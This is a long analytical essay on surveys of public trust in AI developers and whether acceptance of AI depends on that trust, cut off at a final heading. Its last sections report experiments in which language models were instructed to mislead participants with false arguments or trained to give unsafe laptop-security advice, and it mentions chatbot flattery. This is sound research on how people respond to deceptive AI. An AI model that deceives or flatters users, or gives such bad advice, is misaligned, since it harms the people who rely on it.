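The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States. Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 edition. OpenAI's score among Republicans was 12 points higher than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, in a year when it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

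A company can earn a good reputation score through popular products or strong growth, so the score is not a measure of trust. Nearly three-quarters of Americans also have no view of Anthropic's brand, which makes its high rank hard to explain unless the rank mostly reflects the opinions of the minority who follow AI. Still, the 53-place gap between these two direct competitors is evidence against complete spillover, in which people would hold every AI developer responsible for whatever any one of them did.

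### Britain and other countries

British opinion of AI companies is also poor. In a YouGov poll, about three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of them, as Hale (2026) reported on 2 October in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI companies.

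YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) asked 5,697 British adults in January 2025 about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models". This wording covers only developers, unlike the American questions about "businesses" or "tech leaders". However, favourability is a looser attitude than trust. Someone might dislike OpenAI for the electricity its data centres consume and still believe what it publishes about its safety tests.

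Outside the rich English-speaking countries, people are much more positive, at least about the best-known product, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In Laughlin's comparison of 28 countries, net trust in ChatGPT was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada, though Germany and France were close to the American level, at 22 and 20. Differences in the samples and in how people use rating scales probably explain some of the variation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, notes that the Nigerian respondents in another worldwide survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. But the gap of more than 60 points between Nigeria and the United States seems too wide for survey methods alone to explain.

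Most of the international polling in the AI Index covers governments and AI in general, not developers. In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States was lowest at 31%, just below Japan (32%), while Britain was at 39% and Singapore at 81%. Most Singaporeans therefore trust the legal protection that Schneier's social trust requires. Americans mostly lack confidence in both the companies and the government that would have to restrain them.

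One item in the Ipsos survey comes closer to measuring trust in developers. Across all the countries, 48% agreed that they trusted companies that use AI to keep personal data protected. Like Gallup's question, it covers any company with an AI product or service, including banks and retailers as well as the firms that build the models.

### How the wording changes the answer

The American results look less contradictory when each one appears beside its question.

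| Source and date | Party | Trust to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | AI companies | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% trust them a lot or some |
| Pew Research Center, November 2026 | Technology company leaders | Act in the public's best interest | 33% have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence |
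| Laughlin, May 2026 | AI companies | Use AI responsibly | Net score of −14 |
| Laughlin, April 2026 | Ten AI brands, by name | Do the right thing | Average net score of +8.5 |

There is no reason to expect people to give the same answer when asked whether they trust a company to decide how AI develops, to use AI responsibly, and to act in the public interest. Trusting a company to decide how a technology develops means giving it authority over other people. Trusting it to use AI responsibly only requires confidence in how it runs its own business. Trusting it to act in the public interest requires more than that, because a company could use AI carefully and still put its shareholders first.

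The wording of a question can even change whether AI companies or the government comes out ahead. AI companies scored 5 points below the federal government when Anthropic asked who should make decisions about AI, but 14 points above it when Morning Consult asked who would use AI responsibly. In Pew's survey, technology leaders and elected officials were level. Americans may well want the government to set the rules for AI but dislike the thought of officials using it on them.

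Polls about the federal government alone vary just as much. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans told Ipsos in 2025 that they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI "effectively". Later that year, 20% told Anthropic's pollsters that they trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. Differences in sampling could explain some of this spread, but people could also reasonably answer these questions differently, since a regulator may be competent but too close to the industry.

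The results also depend on the answer scale. Pew's 33% combines people who have a great deal of confidence with those who have a fair amount, and only 4% chose the stronger answer. Gallup's figure includes people who trust businesses "some". If trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, it isn't clear that these people trust businesses in that sense, since a person might have some trust in a company and still refuse to give it her medical records.

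Two British polls show that trust in AI depends on the task. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 adults about AI in general and, four days later, 1,187 adults about AI that takes actions. While 28% trusted AI to provide information or recommendations, only 14% trusted it to make decisions or act. Both polls asked about AI systems, so they do not measure trust in developers such as OpenAI or Google.

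### Whether trust is falling

Most of these polls asked their questions only once. To measure change, a pollster has to ask the same question again, usually of a new sample, a design called repeated cross-sections. Pew's 33% can't be compared directly with an older figure for a different question. In 2018, 28% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted major technology companies to do what is right always or most of the time, but the two figures don't necessarily mean that confidence rose by five points over eight years. The 2018 figure does show that low trust in the technology industry predates chatbots, so much of today's distrust can't be a response to anything a chatbot did.

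Gallup has a better series. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually after 2023, then fell by 4 points in 2026, though it remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. If Gallup surveyed a simple random sample of 1,000 people each year, a 4-point fall would be at the edge of what chance could produce. The 10-point fall among adults under 30 would be too large for chance, even with only about 200 of them in each sample. They are about a fifth of the adult population, so they account for roughly half of the overall decline.

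The survey never interviewed the same person twice, but that fall must also reflect people who stayed in the group changing their minds. In a year, about one-twelfth of the group turns 30, and new 18-year-olds take their place. Even if the people who left were typical and none of the newcomers trusted businesses, the group's figure would fall by only about 2.5 points.

Repeated cross-sectional surveys are much less useful for finding out whether trust is easier to lose than to regain, because they show only the balance of gains and losses. A fall from 31% to 27% could mean that 4% of people lost trust and nobody gained it, or that 14% lost it and 10% gained it. Slovic's asymmetry principle is about changes in individuals' trust, so testing it would require surveying the same people again. Pollsters can do this when they keep a standing panel, as Pew and YouGov do.

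Asking people whether their trust has changed is cheaper than measuring it repeatedly. In YouGov's British poll of December 2025, 20% said their trust in AI had increased over the past year, 24% said it had decreased, and half said it had stayed the same. These answers suggest that trust rose for many people and fell for slightly more. But they depend on memory, and people who dislike AI today may overestimate how much they used to like it.

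Morning Consult tracks trust often enough to give some idea of how fast it changes. Its average score for the ten AI brands rose from about 6 at the start of 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The score rose by about 0.7 points a month and fell by about 0.6. If Slovic's principle held for the industry as a whole, one would expect a slow climb and a sudden drop. The series shows neither, but it is weak evidence against the principle. An average of ten brands would obscure a collapse in trust in one company, and because so many people are undecided, the score can move when people form a first opinion, without anyone's existing trust changing.

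The individual scores also moved in different directions. Between April 2025 and April 2026, xAI lost 5.5 points and OpenAI lost 2.2, while Anthropic gained 1.4 and Google's Gemini gained 6. If one company's misconduct was damaging them all, Google was either exempt or had enough good news to outweigh it.

The causes of these changes are harder to establish. Laughlin observes that the downturn coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, incidents involving chatbots and users' mental health or privacy, and the spread of deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings). Only some of that news is about anyone misleading the public. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the same year that their trust fell by 10 points. Young people may have stopped trusting companies simply because they fear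 for their careers, but two annual surveys aren't enough to establish whether one trend caused the other.

Party politics is another possible explanation. Democrats' average net trust in the AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Both groups had access to the same news about chatbots, so their partisan loyalties must have affected either what they heard or how they interpreted it. The pattern would fit the filtering that Poortinga and Pidgeon found, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that Democrats came to associate the industry with President Trump. Gallup's results complicate both explanations, because Republicans had the largest fall of any political group there, from 41% to 35%. Republicans may have lost trust in businesses that use AI but not in the companies that make it.

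Trust in AI companies may also be falling because trust in institutions is falling generally. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies worldwide fell three points in the annual Trust Barometer of the public relations firm Edelman, and that trust fell in nearly every other institution too, including education and health care. An earlier series in Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* found that Americans were losing confidence in institutions of every kind, not only in Amazon, Google and Facebook. A pollster who asked only about AI companies could mistake this general decline for a loss of trust specific to AI.

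Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States and 6.5 in Australia, but rose by 4.6 in Britain and 9.9 in India. People in all four countries were using versions of the same product, so if its errors or flattery were the main influence on trust, its score should have fallen more widely. Local politics, news coverage and economic prospects are likelier explanations for the American trend, though ChatGPT may also have attracted different kinds of new users in each country. Worldwide surveys can also be misleading if the list of countries changes. In the Ipsos series, trust that companies using AI will protect personal data went from 50% in 2023 to 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, but Ipsos did not survey the same set of countries every year.

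Some pollsters ask people directly what changed their behaviour. In September 2026, almost one in four British adults told the polling company Opinium that warnings about AI threatening humanity had led them to use it less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Such answers show what people consider a good reason, but people often misjudge the cause, and a question that mentions the warnings can prompt them to credit the warnings.

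A stronger design would be to interview the same people shortly before and after a company's deception became public, and to ask them about its competitors as well. If trust in OpenAI dropped within days of a revelation about OpenAI while trust in Google held steady, a general loss of faith in institutions could not explain the difference. But if trust in both companies dropped, researchers could not tell whether the revelation had also reduced trust in Google or other bad news that week had reduced trust in both.

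## Whether acceptance of AI depends on trusting its makers

According to one argument, the public must trust AI companies before it will accept AI, because ordinary people cannot evaluate advanced AI themselves and so judge it by the people in charge of it. If they distrust those people, the argument goes, they refuse the technology, and enough refusal can stop it. An opinion article in IPS Journal makes roughly this case. It says that most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning, that public trust depends partly on confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate a technology, and that distrust "can derail an entire technology" in a crisis. On this view, AI companies should worry about distrust because they still need permits for their data centres and more customers.

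A step in this argument may hold for one kind of acceptance but not another. Someone who plans holidays with a chatbot can stop using it, but someone whose benefits claim passes through an AI system has no such choice. Voters can refuse AI on everyone's behalf. A large group of people who accept AI while distrusting its makers would refute the claim that trust is a precondition for acceptance, though trust could still make acceptance more likely.

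### Judging the people in charge

Most people know little about AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) uses an Ipsos survey of 3,727 people aged 16 and over, in which 8% said they knew a lot about AI and 54% only a little. Ipsos recruits this panel by post at random and lends devices to members without internet access, which matters in a survey about technology. The institute, a policy organisation, wants Britain to adopt AI faster.

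People can judge a system's results without knowing how it works. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot wrote, and a tourist soon finds out whether it was right about a museum's opening hours. A patient on warfarin can't check a chatbot's answer this way, because the first sign of an error might be internal bleeding. The claim that people cannot judge AI is therefore stronger for rare or delayed harms than for everyday use, and voters have to think about those harms when they consider rules for the whole industry.

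The standard account is that most people lack detailed knowledge of gene technology, so they base their view of its risks and benefits on information from sources they trust. The psychologist Michael Siegrist gave this account in *Poorer European Countries are Less Concerned about Biotechnology than Richer Countries* (2001). He had already tested a model of this kind on 1,001 Swiss citizens in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In that model, trust in the institutions that use gene technology affects acceptance only indirectly. It makes people see more benefit and less risk, and those two perceptions determine whether they accept the technology.

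The model fitted the Swiss data very well. Yet women in the sample saw less benefit in the technology than men and accepted it less, even though they expressed more trust, so something else outweighed any effect of trust.

If trust stands in for knowledge, it should matter most to people who feel they know least. Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported that pattern in 2000, from 90 students who rated 25 hazards. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and registered their main analysis in advance. They found the opposite pattern, with a slightly stronger link between trust and perceived risk among people who felt they knew a lot about a hazard. In that group, a rise of one standard deviation in trust in the authorities went with a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in perceived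 risk, compared with 0.15 among people who felt they knew little.

Pauer and colleagues also found, in an analysis they had not planned in detail, that trust mattered more to people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard. This finding would apply better to AI in a benefits office than to a chatbot. However, the difference between low and high control was again only 0.03, which is weak support for a new theory. The participants were also young, at 27 on average, and AI was not among the hazards.

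People who judge AI by who is in charge of it may be thinking of someone other than its developer. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) surveyed 275 Australians, one of whom did not have high trust in healthcare AI but trusted healthcare providers to choose ethical technology. According to the Tony Blair Institute, British government research on data sharing found that people cared more about which organisations took part than about the safeguards. They trusted the National Health Service and academic researchers, but had less trust in social media companies and the government. People might therefore accept AI from a developer they don't trust if a hospital they trust provides it.

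### Whether trust comes first

Siegrist's Swiss data came from one survey, so they can't show whether trust or acceptance came first. He used structural equation modelling, in which a researcher specifies which attitudes influence which, works out the correlations that would result, and compares them with the observed ones. A good fit counts against some rival models, but a model with the influence reversed can often produce the same correlations.

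Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British data on genetically modified (GM) food to compare two accounts of how trust relates to acceptance. In the first, trust in regulation shapes how people see the food's risks and benefits, which in turn affects whether they accept it. In the second, people's answers about risk, benefit and trust all express a general feeling for or against GM food. The data supported the second account better. Trust seemed to be a sign of acceptance rather than a reason for it, and general feeling explained much of the overlap between people's answers. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reached a similar conclusion about trust in sources of information. People's attitudes to GM food appeared to determine how far they trusted a source, and that trust did not appear to change how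 they reacted to the information.

Suppose a translator opposes AI because she expects it to take her work. She may also tell a pollster that she distrusts OpenAI, and her answers will add to the correlation between distrust and opposition. But if OpenAI became scrupulously honest, she would still expect to lose her work and would still oppose AI, so a company could not win back people like her by repairing its reputation. A scandal about a misleading safety report would likewise give her a new argument but hardly change her position.

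Pauer and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side. In that research, people's trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how they responded afterwards. Their reactions to the accident can't have caused trust they had already expressed, but a liking for nuclear power could have produced both the trust and the reactions.

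Siegrist himself became more cautious. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), a review of the field, he concluded that how much trust matters depends on the hazard and the group of people, and that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. He called for experiments to test whether trust influences attitudes to a technology or follows from them. Both may happen, perhaps in the same person. Until the direction is settled, a correlation between distrusting AI companies and rejecting AI is weak evidence that the distrust causes the rejection.

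### Using AI without trusting its makers

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Less than a year earlier, only 15% of Americans said in an Anthropic poll that they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by IPS Journal, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared.

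This contrast is weaker than it seems because OpenAI's figure is self-reported and worldwide, including countries such as India where trust in ChatGPT is high, while the polls are American. The two totals also don't show whether the people who use AI are the ones who distrust its makers. The Australian health survey has the same problem. Almost half of the participants (49.1%) used AI outside healthcare at least once a day and only 16.4% had high or very high trust in AI in healthcare, but someone may reasonably like AI in other settings and doubt it in healthcare.

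The best-known evidence that distrust keeps people from using AI is from the Tony Blair Institute. When Ipsos asked about barriers to using generative AI, the most common answer was a lack of trust in AI content, chosen by 38% of respondents. The institute's summary shortens this to "lack of trust in AI", which is broader than the answer people chose. A person who has heard that chatbots invent court cases doubts the system's ability but may have no opinion of the company that made it. Two other common answers, privacy (32%) and ethics (28%), come closer to a judgement of developers, since the companies decide what happens to users' conversations. Fewer people chose cost (15%) or lack of access (3%).

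People who name something as a barrier to using AI may still use it. Distrust of AI content was a significant concern even among people who used AI at least once a week. Younger people cited it more often than older people, although they were more favourable to AI overall. Over-55s were more likely to say they just weren't interested. If distrust of the content determined whether people used AI, it would probably be concentrated among those who don't use it.

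People who use AI tend to view it more favourably. Among people who never used generative AI, 56% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. The institute's analysis, which adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, also found weekly users more likely to see AI as an opportunity. The institute calls the relationship potentially circular, because optimists may be quicker to try AI and good experiences may turn users into optimists. Both of these can happen without people trusting a developer.

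People have reasons to use AI even when they distrust its maker. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports research in which perceived usefulness predicted adoption better than ease of use did. That comparison did not include trust, so it is only weak evidence that usefulness might outweigh trust. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people need little trust when they see little risk, so a chatbot could gain a billion users for low-stakes tasks even if few of them had much trust in its maker.

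Some people also have little choice, because an employer requires the system or a search engine puts an AI answer above its results. Others may be in a hurry, which could explain unchecked use of AI as easily as trust could. The Tony Blair Institute cites research by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two-thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without verifying it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI.

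People can therefore use AI without trusting its developers, at least when the stakes are low. Trust could still affect how many people use AI and for what. Nearly half of British adults had not used generative AI in the year before the survey. A company with a better reputation might have persuaded some of them to try it, or persuaded existing users to share their medical records with it.

### Tolerating what others do with AI

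People's tolerance of AI varies widely with its purpose. In Ipsos polling reported by the Tony Blair Institute, 66% of British adults were comfortable with AI that analyses traffic data to keep roads moving, but only 10% with AI that analyses people's political preferences to target advertising at them. In the 2025 survey, 40% were comfortable with AI that personalises training at work, but only 17% with AI that monitors employees' performance. One developer could supply the model for all four uses, so trust in the developer can't explain why people welcome one and reject another. The difference may lie in who benefits, since smoother traffic helps the public while monitoring employees mainly helps employers.

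Trust might still raise or lower a person's tolerance of every use at once. Siegrist found signs of something like this in attitudes to gene technology. People rated medical applications well above food applications, but those who accepted one application tended to accept others. General trust in the institutions would produce that pattern, and so would the general feeling that Poortinga and Pidgeon describe.

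Oversight may make up for a lack of trust in the developer. Many of the Australian patients wanted a doctor to review whatever the AI system produced. More than 70% of British adults said that stricter laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that the Tony Blair Institute cites. Across 30 countries, people were also more excited about AI where they had more trust in their government to regulate it. This is roughly what Schneier's idea of social trust would predict. (The comparison between countries may also reflect the fact that people in some countries are more optimistic about everything.)

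A person who objects to a system that others run usually can't stop it alone. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible benefit fraud, and claimants could not opt out. Opponents succeeded in ending it through the courts, but they were challenging a government department that combined people's data, not a company that had misled its customers.

### Support for slowing or banning AI

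*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether trust in developers affects political support. It uses a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, with quotas that matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. On average, respondents rated their trust in companies at 3.42 out of 7 and in governments at 3.09.

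The measure of trust in the industry combined that rating of companies with answers on whether the creators of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, put safety over profits and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The measure of trust in government combined a rating with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Trust in AI covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing systems. Perceived risk covered harm to oneself, to people in the United States and to future generations, as well as human extinction.

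The researchers then tried to predict support for two kinds of restriction. The first was slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The second was banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in machines. Each number below is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the attitude on the left, holding constant the other attitudes in the model and characteristics such as age, income and politics.

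| Attitude | Slowdown, without perceived risk | Slowdown, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies were less likely to want a slowdown. Someone whose trust in companies was 1.8 points higher on the seven-point scale would score about 0.4 points lower on support for slowing development (coefficient −0.27). Trust in the systems was more strongly linked to both policies than trust in the companies was.

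Once Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. They suggest that trust in the private sector may matter mostly through its effect on how risky AI seems, as Siegrist's model implies. The result fits Poortinga and Pidgeon's account equally well, in which a general dislike of AI makes people distrust the companies, see more danger and want a ban. The link between company trust and support for bans also depended on how the researchers measured trust in government. When they switched to the single rating, the coefficient for companies was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero even before they added perceived risk.

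The coefficients for government trust are positive only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and AI systems. Without that adjustment, people who rated governments higher were less keen on a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), because they tended to trust companies and AI systems as well. The positive relationship is also much weaker with the single rating, at 0.09 for each policy. The two extra questions are about whether governments can regulate AI, and people who think regulation would work have an obvious reason to ask for it.

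Bullock and colleagues say they could not test cause and effect. People can also support these restrictions without refusing AI. A respondent could use ChatGPT every day and still want to ban machines smarter than humans, and average support for the bans was above the middle of the scale. The survey is also from 2023, when most people had known about chatbots for only a few months.

### Genetically modified food, nuclear power and vaccines

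Those who call trust a precondition for acceptance often point to technologies that the public has rejected. According to IPS Journal, biotechnology enjoyed high public confidence in the early 1990s, but European countries were considering bans on GM organisms by the end of the decade. Opposition to GM food did grow, according to *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000), which draws on a Europe-wide survey from November 1999.

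The same Europeans still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. A general collapse of trust in scientists or regulators should have reduced that support too, although distrust of seed companies might not have, since other companies often made the medicines. The authors' explanation is that people are unwilling to accept the risks where they see moral difficulties or no real benefit.

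Siegrist found a similar pattern when comparing 17 European countries, using surveys from 1996 and 1997. Countries where people thought GM food more useful were nearly always those where people were keener for society to encourage it (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation for medical uses was 0.87. Countries where people saw more risk in GM food tended to support it less (−0.65), but perceived risk had almost no relation to support for medical uses (0.02). People in richer countries were less favourable to both, possibly because better crops offer less to people who already eat well. Newspapers in richer countries also ran more stories that covered only risks. Siegrist did not measure trust in this study, but trust in ChatGPT also tends to be lower in richer countries.

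Americans were wary of GM food as well. IPS Journal reports that 37% believed it was safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020, but does not give the wording of either question. Some surveys on the subject let people answer that they don't know enough to say. If only the 2020 survey did, the share who answered "safe" would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Low confidence did not keep the technology out of America. Most of the maize and soya that American farmers grow is genetically modified, and shoppers eat it whether or not they think it is safe. Similar doubts had very different consequences in Europe and America, so politics and the food trade must have decided much of the outcome.

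Germany's decision to give up nuclear power is the clearest example of a government abandoning a widely used technology. After Fukushima and the protests that followed, Germany announced that it would close all its nuclear plants by 2022. The Tony Blair Institute blames the decision for greater use of fossil fuels and higher electricity prices, and warns against "Fukushima moments" for AI. But the accident happened in Japan, and German operators had not caused it or lied about it. People can conclude from an accident that reactors can fail without distrusting anyone. Germany had also passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the accident revived an old policy. Britain and France kept their reactors after the accident.

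Vaccination is a better example of individuals refusing something because they distrust the people behind it. According to IPS Journal, the share of Americans who considered vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The article attributes the decline mainly to falling trust in institutions, since many sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety and that nobody discloses side effects honestly. It does not test that explanation against others it mentions, such as party loyalty. The poll also measures opinion rather than vaccination, so a parent whose answer changed from "extremely important" to "very important" may still have their children fully vaccinated. O'Neill, however, describes British parents who did act on their doubts by refusing the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

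Unlike GM food and vaccines, AI has a large number of people who choose to use it every week and can see for themselves what they get from it. European shoppers who avoided GM food gave up almost nothing, because ordinary food was on the same shelf and tasted the same. People have to take a vaccine's benefit on trust, because nothing happens when it works, whereas a student can see the benefit when a chatbot explains a difficult equation. Refusal also has different effects, since a small minority of unvaccinated children can be enough for a measles outbreak, while the main effect of the same proportion of people giving up chatbots would be a small loss of sales for developers.

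Daily use does not always protect a technology. Millions of Germans used nuclear electricity until the plants closed, but they could give it up without noticing because electricity from gas works equally well. People would notice at once if their chatbots disappeared, but they might not notice if a government refused permission for a new data centre or forbade a company to train a more powerful model. The bans in the survey by Bullock and colleagues were of this kind, so voters could support them without giving up anything they already use.

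## Experiments on what people do after a system misleads them

Surveys can't establish whether a deception changes people's trust, because the people who hear about it may already have disliked AI. This is partly why Siegrist called for experiments. When researchers decide at random who gets honest advice and who gets false advice, any later difference between the two groups comes from the advice or from chance. But the deceptions have to be mild and brief. Participants might misjudge a physics question or set up a practice laptop badly, but researchers can't expose them to serious harms such as losing their savings or taking the wrong drug.

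### Whether people notice

A false answer can damage trust only if people learn or suspect that it was false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people detect false answers. Participants in four experiments answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The adviser was usually one of OpenAI's language models, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, with false claims if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

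Some participants got feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Others had to judge the adviser by what it wrote. The table gives the share of people who switched in the fifth conversation with an AI adviser.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
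| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, a bad record reduced the adviser's influence, but 61% of people in the first experiment still switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong all four times. Some of them might have switched anyway because they were unsure of their first answer. Jones and colleagues put that share at about 40%, assuming that a person with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

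In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among people who got feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser with a perfect record and 21% to one that had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 67% trusted an adviser that had been right four times, and gave up a correct answer when it was wrong. Only 38% fell for the same kind of claim when they had no feedback about the adviser's record. So feedback protected people from the bad adviser but seems to have made them more likely to believe the good one when it was wrong. Bashir and colleagues left this danger out of their simulations.

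Even without feedback, participants in the third experiment resisted false arguments more often than true ones. During the first four conversations, an adviser that disagreed with them won them over 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They also rated the adviser that was always wrong as more deceptive. Yet in the fifth conversation, participants whose adviser had always been wrong gave in to it about as often as those whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If that is right, someone could notice several of a chatbot's errors and still rely on it for the next question.

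Participants learned from feedback that the adviser had been wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, people whose adviser was never right rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. Those whose adviser was right half the time rated both explanations at 4.9. In both groups, the adviser had in fact been instructed to mislead. The man who asked about ibuprofen has the same difficulty telling error from deception. Honest errors and deliberate deception may therefore do similar damage to trust at first, and their effects may differ only after someone else explains what happened.

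### Why reliance starts high

People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and to defer once the adviser had proved itself. The fourth experiment, which recruited American adults online, compared AI advisers with human participants in the same role. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people changed their minds 83% of the time with an AI and 50% with a human. They weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

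The experiments don't settle why reliance starts so high, but the AI's arguments are probably part of the reason. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message with the AI's answer, so participants were evidently not deferring to anything that carried an AI label. In the fourth experiment, the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and the AI used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The humans were also a weak comparison, because they often had to argue for an answer they had rejected themselves, on a subject they knew little about.

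Other features of the experiments may have made people easier to persuade. Participants earned nothing for accuracy and had little emotional stake in questions such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The AI also succeeded more often when its first message flattered the participant, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

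These results make the word "trust" in the paper's title questionable. Someone who changes an answer after reading a plausible calculation may trust the calculation and have no view of the adviser. The one-line messages are a better measure of trust in the source because they contained no argument. People followed them much less often, though a good record still made a difference. With feedback, 25% of people followed a message from an AI that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong.

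The evidence about feedback is strongest for a narrow group, the psychology students at one American university who took part in the first three experiments. Five conversations in one sitting also may not show how people behave over months of use. But the feedback was probably better than people get in ordinary life, because participants learned the right answer within minutes from a source they had no reason to doubt. A person who asks a chatbot about a career change or a quarrel with a friend may never learn whether the advice was good.

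### Following advice that people distrust

People may act on bad advice even when they doubt it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its final answer.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, found a similar gap between trust and reliance in practical work. They asked 15 people who were not cybersecurity professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help, and told them the purpose was to find out how useful the chatbot was. For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock.

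Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions had been. For the tasks with bad advice, Lit and colleagues classed 17 responses as distrust and 11 as trust, yet participants acted on the bad advice in 16 of the 30 tasks. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no other way to do the job. Another, who disliked AI in general, opened two firewall ports as the chatbot advised. Both would count as users in statistics on AI adoption, despite their reservations.

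Participants mainly rejected advice that conflicted with something they already knew. Most recognized that they shouldn't disable the screen lock on a computer that might hold customers' names and addresses. Fewer objected to running several antivirus programs at once, which is bad practice but sounds like extra protection. Participants also tended to rate the chatbot as more trustworthy when its directions led them to the right menu, even if they should have left the setting there alone.

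The design of Lit and colleagues' study encouraged participants to follow the chatbot's advice. They had no internet access, the chatbot supposedly came from their new employer, and their written tasks included instructions to act on its advice. Still, many employees are in much the same position when their company gives them a chatbot and a deadline. With only 15 participants, the proportions are very uncertain. The researchers revealed the deception at the end but asked about trust only before the reveal, so the study can't show how discovering the deception affected trust.

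### What changes when people learn of the manipulation

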